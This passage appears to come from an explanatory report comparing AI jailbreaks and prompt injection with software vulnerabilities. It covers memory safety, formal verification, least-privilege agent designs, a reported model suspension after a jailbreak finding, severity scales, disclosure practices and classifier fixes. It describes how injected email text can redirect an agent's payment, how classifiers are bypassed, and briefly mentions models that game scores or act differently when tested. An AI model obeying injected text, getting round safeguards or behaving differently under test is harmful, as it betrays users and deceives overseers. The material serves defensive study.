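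Models have become much harder to inject since then, so training clearly helps. But it only makes successful prompt injections rarer, whereas parameterised queries make SQL injection impossible. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they can do, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

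### Memory errors and safer languages

Memory errors account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities, according to government and industry figures cited by Williams-King and colleagues. They also make up about two thirds of the numbered public records on Anthropic's list. In the paper's example, a program in the language C sets aside space for 100 numbers, in positions 0 to 99, and then writes a 7 to position 100. C doesn't check whether that position is within the allotted space, so the 7 overwrites whatever is stored next to it, in this case another variable. An attacker who controls both the position and the value can often build on such an error to gain full control of the computer.

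Engineers spent decades making these errors harder to exploit. Memory tagging, a feature of some ARM processors, gives each block of memory one of 16 tags and stops the program if it tries to reach a block using a pointer with a different tag. An attacker who has to guess the tag will be right about one time in 16, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. Such measures make attacks harder, much as classifiers and account bans make jailbreaking harder, but they don't fix the error.

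Memory-safe languages prevent errors such as writing past the end of an array. In Rust, an attempt to do this stops the program before the write happens. The compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that might use memory after giving it up. Programmers can switch off some of these checks, but only in sections marked "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look.

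The best-known measurements come from Google, which began writing most new Android code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code unchanged. Memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, and from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. In 2025 Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The true ratio may be smaller than 5,000 to one, because the Rust code is newer and people have had less time to find its flaws, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion that Rust greatly reduces memory vulnerabilities.

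A Rust program can still have other kinds of flaw, such as letting the wrong person log in or accepting an order for a negative number of items. But a developer who has removed memory errors doesn't have to worry that an attacker will find a cleverer one. No change to a language model's training has ruled out any type of jailbreak in this way. Claude v1.3 appeared to resist role-play attacks completely in 2023, but researchers had tested only some of the possible role-plays.

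### Proofs about programs

Programmers can use formal verification to guarantee more than the absence of one kind of error. They write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and prove that the code satisfies it. A proof checker, itself a small and heavily scrutinised program, confirms every step.

The landmark case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved in 2009 that the C code never does anything its specification doesn't allow, whatever the input. So if the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows and never crashes. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured kernel prevents one program from altering or reading another's data without permission. The original proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly, and it doesn't rule out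 timing leaks, where a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

Verifying a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). CompCert, a verified compiler, took about three person-years. Hardly any team could put this much work into verifying ordinary software.

AI has cut the cost dramatically. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, working from tests that already existed. These were fuzz tests, which feed a program a stream of random inputs and wait for a crash. An input of only ten bytes has about 10²⁴ possible values, so fuzzing can never try them all. Claude proved instead that

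for every input s smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on s

where a normal exit excludes crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. There were 239 such test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the work took a few weeks. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Along the way Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. The libexpat overflow was one.

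The seL4 proof, which took 20 person-years, covers everything the kernel does. Claude's proofs, which took a few weeks, show only that a library always exits normally, so it could still return wrong answers. They also apply only to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, a type far less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers, and don't cover parts of a library that the tests never reach. The processor limit may not last long. Eight days later, the security company Zellic announced a machine-checked proof covering everything a complete x86 program does while running on Linux (Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

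Claude may have made many false starts in writing the proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because the checker accepts only valid steps. This is a nearly ideal way to use an unreliable system, but it requires a specification to check against. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part of verification is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) makes the same point to enthusiasts of another verification tool, that nobody can verify a property without first having one.

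### What could one verify about a neural network?

A neural network is a program, and a fairly simple one, consisting mostly of multiplication and addition. In principle, one can prove things about it. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂

Each difference is at most 1, so h₁ and h₂ are at most 1 and the output is at most 2. This proves a bound for infinitely many inputs without testing any of them, but the bound is looser than it needs to be. At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero at a time, so the output never exceeds 1. The method gives 2 because it bounds each unit separately. This gap grows from layer to layer, and in a deep network the bounds soon become useless. An exact method has to consider which units are at zero, which gives up to 2ⁿ cases for n units.

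In 2017 Guy Katz and his co-authors managed this for networks with 300 such units, using a search that skips most of the cases. The networks were built for a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. They had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state what they wanted the networks to do. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that all is clear.

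A leading language model has vastly more units, but specification is a bigger problem than size. Computers and proof methods improve, and Claude's 180 million lines would have seemed absurd a few years ago. Someone may eventually prove that no prompt can make a large model reveal a particular secret key, but nobody has an equally exact statement about harmful help for a checker to verify.

Williams-King and colleagues recognise this. They discuss proposals in which an AI system must prove that an action is harmless before simple software lets it act, and note that the theorems people care about concern human intentions, which are hard to formalise. They also describe one alternative in which the system estimates the probability of harm, allowing for its uncertainty about what counts as harm, and doesn't act when a cautious estimate is too high. That could make a model more careful, but the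 estimate would come from another learned model, which an attacker could try to mislead, so it wouldn't provide a guarantee like seL4's.

The software around a model is easier to verify than the model itself because it consists of ordinary programs. With existing tools, a developer could prove that no answer leaves the server until the classifier has scored it, and that an account without clearance never reaches the unrestricted model. The first proof would show that the classifier always runs, but not that its scores are correct.

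### Six lessons from cybersecurity

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, the paper by Williams-King and colleagues, argues that AI developers are repeating old mistakes. It draws six lessons.

| Lesson from cybersecurity | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|
| Defenders can't win where data can act as code, so they should change the environment | Prompt injection |
| Defenders fall behind if attacks cost far less than defences | The search for jailbreaks |
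| Security added late leaves gaps | Safety training after pretraining |
| Participants with their own aims will exploit a shared system of rules | Models that get a high score in ways the developer didn't intend |
| Malicious software can behave well under test | Models that act differently when tested |
| Systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods | Highly capable future models |

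The fourth and fifth are about a model's own conduct, so they have little bearing on users' attempts to jailbreak it. The sixth is sound advice, but developers can't follow it yet because they lack a specification. The other three can be compared with what has happened since the paper came out in January 2025.

The first lesson describes prompt injection well, but the paper overstates the promise of the remedy. It lists separating system prompts from user prompts among the ideas that developers could borrow from software. David C would answer that the model has nowhere to put the boundary. Developers can build one outside the model, and designs that do so are the most successful method borrowed from software security so far. The lesson doesn't apply to an ordinary jailbreak, because the user is entitled to give instructions and so no data has been passed off as a command.

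On the second lesson, the paper predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences. Attackers did keep winning, but experts came to need hours instead of minutes to break the best biological safeguards. Developers achieved this with the sort of layered, imperfect measures that the paper considers inadequate. The lesson still holds, because those developers followed its recommendation and spent heavily to change the balance of costs.

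The paper's example counts partly against the third lesson. Internet routing is insecure because network operators can announce false routes and pull in other people's traffic. Instead of rebuilding the internet to prevent this, engineers put encryption on top, so a browser can exchange secrets with a bank over an untrusted network. A hijacker can still cut the connection but can't read the encrypted data. Security added late can work very well if the new layer doesn't rely on the old one being secure. Rules about who may log in meet that condition, but safety training doesn't, because it adjusts the same weights that hold the dangerous knowledge.

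### Least privilege for AI agents

If a model can't reliably tell instructions from data, developers can limit the damage when it confuses the two. David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a 1980s computer security term for a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less. In the original case, a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission told it to save output under the name of the billing file there, and it overwrote the company's bills. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by having it act with the permissions of whoever made the request. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers have to build the protection into the system around them.

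The principle of least privilege says that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that can read email but can't send anything can't forward messages to a stranger, even if hidden text in one of them persuades it to try. David C recommends assuming that an attacker who controls the text a model reads also controls every tool the model can use, and asking what the worst outcome would be. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to open the recipient's files, so the model shouldn't be able to open them while it reads that email.

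Applied strictly, the rule would make many assistants useless, since people want them to read an email and then act on it. More elaborate designs separate the reading from the acting. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. David C cites it as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection by design.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice. An ordinary agent reads the email and then decides what to do next:

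next action = model(request, email)

The email is one of the inputs, so anything written in it can affect the action. A design that plans first splits the work:

steps = planner(request)
values = reader(email)

The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program to find the plumber's latest email, get the amount and account number, and make the payment. A second model reads the email, but it has no tools and can only fill in those two values. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before paying, it applies a rule, such as requiring an account number from an email to match a payee the user has already approved.

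Even if hidden text in the invoice completely fools the reader, it can't add a step, because the planner never receives it. It also can't send money to a new account. These guarantees don't depend on an attack success rate, and a better attack doesn't weaken them, much as a more cleverly written customer name doesn't defeat a parameterised query. The program that enforces them is conventional software with a short specification, so engineers could verify it.

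The guarantee doesn't cover every prompt injection. The hidden text can still change the amount from $200 to $900, and the payment will go through unless another rule limits it or requires the user to confirm. If the user wants a summary of the email, the attacker can slant it. The design also makes the system less useful. It can't handle "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text, and a plan written in advance can't adapt if the invoice turns out to be a link to a website. Somebody also has to write the rules, and users who are asked to confirm too often get into the habit of clicking yes.

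Two older software engineering practices help with tasks that don't suit such a design. Isolation means running the agent on a separate machine or account that holds no passwords or private files it doesn't need. Defence in depth means assuming that any one barrier will fail and putting another behind it. A prompt that deceives a model may also deceive the model checking it, but it can't expose a password that isn't on the machine. David C's version of defence in depth includes logging the agent's tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an injection over several attempts, and the log may show the failed calls before one succeeds.

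### When the attacker is the user

These methods do much less to stop someone who asks a chatbot for forbidden knowledge. In the payment example, the designer could trust the request and distrust the email, but in a jailbreak the request itself is the attack, and it goes straight to the planner. Limiting the model to the user's privileges doesn't help, because the attacker is already using those privileges. There may also be no action to block, since the harm is in the text of the answer and the system is designed to deliver text to the user.

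Isolation helps somewhat when the harm depends on tools. A coding agent without internet access can't break into a hospital's network, even if a user has jailbroken it. But it can still write the exploit, and the user can run it elsewhere.

Least privilege applied to knowledge would mean that a model contains only the knowledge its users are entitled to. A homework tutor doesn't need advanced virology. Filtering the training data is an attempt at this, and Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos approximates it with classifiers and vetted accounts. An operating system can restrict access far more finely, by giving each user some files and not others. A model's knowledge isn't stored in files, and nobody can yet separate the weights that encode pharmacology from those that encode poisons and grant access to only one set.

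## How are jailbreaks reported, graded and fixed compared with software vulnerabilities?

Over several decades, software makers have settled on a routine for handling the flaws that outsiders keep finding in their products. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker repairs it, and then they publish the details. AI developers have copied parts of this routine for jailbreaks. But in June 2026 a jailbreak report led the US government to force a leading model offline within about a day, before anyone had agreed how serious the jailbreak was.

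### What happens when someone finds a software flaw

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, software that many programs use to keep records of their activity. In late November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba privately told Log4j's maintainers that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a certain kind of text. The maintainers released a fixed version in December, when details of the flaw were already spreading online.

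In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a software flaw keeps quiet about it for an agreed period, the embargo, so that the maker can prepare a patch before criminals learn about the flaw. If the maker ignores the report, or the flaw affects many companies, the finder can go to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated such cases since 1988. CERT/CC contacts the affected companies and normally publishes the flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch is ready. The deadline gives companies a reason to hurry and prevents them from suppressing a report.

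A publicly known software flaw usually has a CVE identifier, which is its number in a shared public register, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The non-profit FIRST runs CVSS, which is now in version 4.0, according to Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*. The score depends on fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attacker needs a password, and how much damage can follow. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives anyone on the internet full control of a machine typically scores 9.8, or 7.8 if the attacker first needs an ordinary account on that machine. Log4Shell, listed as CVE-2021-44228, scored 10.

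The first fix for Log4j was incomplete, so the maintainers had to release further versions, and some companies took months to install them. But anyone who ran a server could look up the vulnerability's CVE number, see how urgent the problem was and find out which version to install.

Jailbreaks have no widely used register like the CVE list for software vulnerabilities. Prompt injections sometimes receive CVE identifiers when they affect a particular product. In 2025, for example, Microsoft assigned one to an attack that could make its Copilot assistant leak a user's data. A jailbreak that works only some of the time is hard to confirm, because an engineer may see it fail a few times and dismiss the report. It may also fail because the developer has changed the model or its classifiers since the researcher tested them.

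### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and met no objection. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

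Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening to share its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said only that there was a national security threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter that put both models under export controls.

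Export controls usually stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. These covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries and those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m. The rules also caused problems inside the company, where many employees born abroad needed the models for their work.

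On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

### Was it a jailbreak?

Sources familiar with the report told Axios that Amazon had accessed Mythos capabilities that threatened national security. An administration official said the government was less worried about other models because none was more capable than Mythos. Another source, who knew the government's thinking, blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

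Anthropic officials told the government that the technique was fairly simple, that it worked on other models and that it didn't reveal a flaw in Fable's safety systems. After more than two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, Anthropic acknowledged that the technique had bypassed a safeguard but said it had exposed only routine defensive work. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the prompt had reached only the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution.

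Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding people who report flaws. After reading the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shared with her, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the model had done what it was supposed to do. She thought the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings justified.

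All three accounts agree that the prompt produced the answers, but they differ on how dangerous those answers were. The usual definition of a jailbreak doesn't resolve the difference, because that definition depends on what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Fable's classifiers have a safety margin, so a prompt could get past them without producing anything that would help a criminal.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the particular vulnerabilities in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon might have tried it only on easy targets. A better test would be to use the technique to look for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and see whether the classifiers still block it. Anthropic says that the technique unlocked only one borderline behaviour, but the company was judging its own product. Anthropic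 also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the alarm elsewhere in the government.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which scores cyber-related jailbreaks on four axes.

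| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
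| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic separates skill in hacking, which matters for capability gain, from skill in using language models, which matters for ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter could reproduce might still produce output that helps the best hackers.

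Assessors can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the model found a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique. This rule makes it harder for a company to play down a finding after scoring the axes, though the company could still choose low scores.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would have a capability gain of zero and be rated CJS-0. The government could have disputed that score, so the scale might not have ended the argument in June. But it would have focused the argument on whether other available tools could do the same work, which both sides could test.

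CVSS measures what a flaw allows an attacker to do to a vulnerable system, while the CJS scale measures how much a jailbreak helps the attacker compared with not having it. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, output that would have helped attackers in December 2021 would be CJS-0 today. Log4Shell's CVSS score is still 10, because an unpatched server is as exposed as it was in 2021.

A CJS level can therefore go out of date quickly. It can fall as other tools improve, or rise suddenly if someone posts a secret technique online. It also depends on competitors' models. If several companies sell equally capable models, each could argue that a jailbreak of its own model adds little to what the others already offer. Each may be right about its own jailbreak, but that would be a poor reason for all of them to leave their jailbreaks unfixed.

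Other scales put the emphasis elsewhere. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, uses the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where BV and BM measure how many vendors and models the technique affects, RT measures how easily it adapts to other subjects, and FD measures how dangerous the output is, as 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, a technique with full marks for everything except danger scores 7 out of 10. Anthropic's scale would put it at CJS-0 if the output gave attackers nothing new. The difference is partly one of purpose. A bounty programme may want to reward a technique that affects the whole industry, while Anthropic wants to know which reports need an urgent response.

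In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, released the first version of a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) likened it to CVSS. The scale's categories closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft, but three have new names: capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The scale also has broader support than the draft. Representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed it in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic had named in June.

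The new scale still covers only hacking, so it can't be used to rate a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum is taking public comments until 21 December and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings and whether those ratings match real differences in risk. Even a consistent severity score can still leave out how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Software companies found this with CVSS, and security researchers created a separate system, EPSS, to estimate that likelihood. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) recommends that AI developers learn from both systems.

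### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A severity scale helps little if the developer never receives the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. Their main complaints were that many companies have no official channel, that existing channels usually impose broad non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), and that companies grade the reports themselves.

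OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, be accepted and sign an NDA before submitting a jailbreak. The company then grades it by criteria the researcher can't see. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. It's unclear whether a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

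Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it started after the Fable suspension, is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle reports about hacking. They want the same terms for reports of jailbreaks that help with weapons.

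Other companies may not answer a researcher's report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of Grok, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from responding, because a record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. They don't have direct evidence that any company ignored a report for this reason.

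Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which now includes xAI, exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have. Google says fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it directs people to the reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen a few examples. They also tried Google's tools and found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but can't explain the jailbreak technique that produced it and gets no acknowledgement. On a separate form for reporting illegal content, Google warns that it may take no action.

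Companies have a legitimate reason to want secrecy, because a criminal could use a jailbreak before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. In software, most of the danger passes once people have installed the patch, so the embargo can end. A published jailbreak may still help attackers after the fix, either as a starting point for variations or because it works on another company's model. The case for lasting secrecy is therefore stronger than in software, at least for the prompts themselves.

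The argument for hiding that a jailbreak existed is much weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs continue to cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers should also be free to warn governments and other affected companies. If a company grades jailbreak reports itself, it should publish the criteria and ideally allow an appeal to an independent expert.

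In the longer term, they want an independent body to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would grade reports, warn every affected developer at the same time and publish how long each one takes to fix its models. Parts of such a system exist. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers don't have to respond to the reports.

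### What it means to fix a jailbreak

After receiving a good jailbreak report, a developer usually retrains a classifier, because it can seldom repair a particular line of code. The developer gathers prompts that use the technique, generates many variations, adds harmless prompts that look similar, and trains the classifier to tell the jailbreaks from the harmless prompts. It then has to check that the new classifier still blocks older jailbreaks and doesn't block too much ordinary use.

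Anthropic trained such a classifier in response to Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The fix therefore probably did little to keep those vulnerabilities from an attacker. The fix would matter more if the technique could also unlock abilities that only Fable has.

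The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even a small increase can be irritating, because programmers send so many requests. Suppose each harmless request has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged. In a session of 200 requests, a programmer has an 18% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If the rate rises to 0.5%, that chance rises to 63%. Most software patches don't repeatedly interrupt legitimate users in this way.

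Google and its critics disagree mainly about how well the retraining protects against variants. In a 2024 study of "rapid response", Alwin Peng and colleagues generated many similar prompts from one example of each jailbreak strategy and fine-tuned a classifier on them. Their best method cut the success rate of attacks like those examples by a factor of more than 240, and of less similar attacks by a factor of more than 15. If a technique had worked on 60% of attempts, reductions of 240 and 15 times would lower that rate to 0.25% for the similar attacks and 4% for the less similar ones. An attacker who made 25 independent attempts at 4% would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

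These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a developer can quickly do something useful, even if Google is right that a lasting solution will take years. The UK AI Security Institute also expected testers to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had blocked in GPT-5.6 Sol. A fast partial fix helps more when the provider also closes accounts after failed attempts, because the attacker then can't keep trying variants.

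Unlike most software makers, developers that host their own models can deploy a new classifier for every user at once. Log4j's maintainers had to wait for thousands of companies to install their patch. This speed helps only if developers act, and even a new release doesn't guarantee that they have dealt with old reports. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

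Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a fix reaches those copies only if their users install it. Installed software has a similar problem, but the owner of a vulnerable server wants the patch because the flaw puts the owner at risk. The user of an open-weight model may be the person the fix is meant to stop.

Developers therefore have to assess the danger before they publish the weights. For its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI did this by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its high-risk threshold in biology. This test is a better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, because it measures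 what the model can do if its safeguards fail. But people who have the weights can keep retraining them with better methods, and the developer can't withdraw the model if its estimate turns out to be too low.
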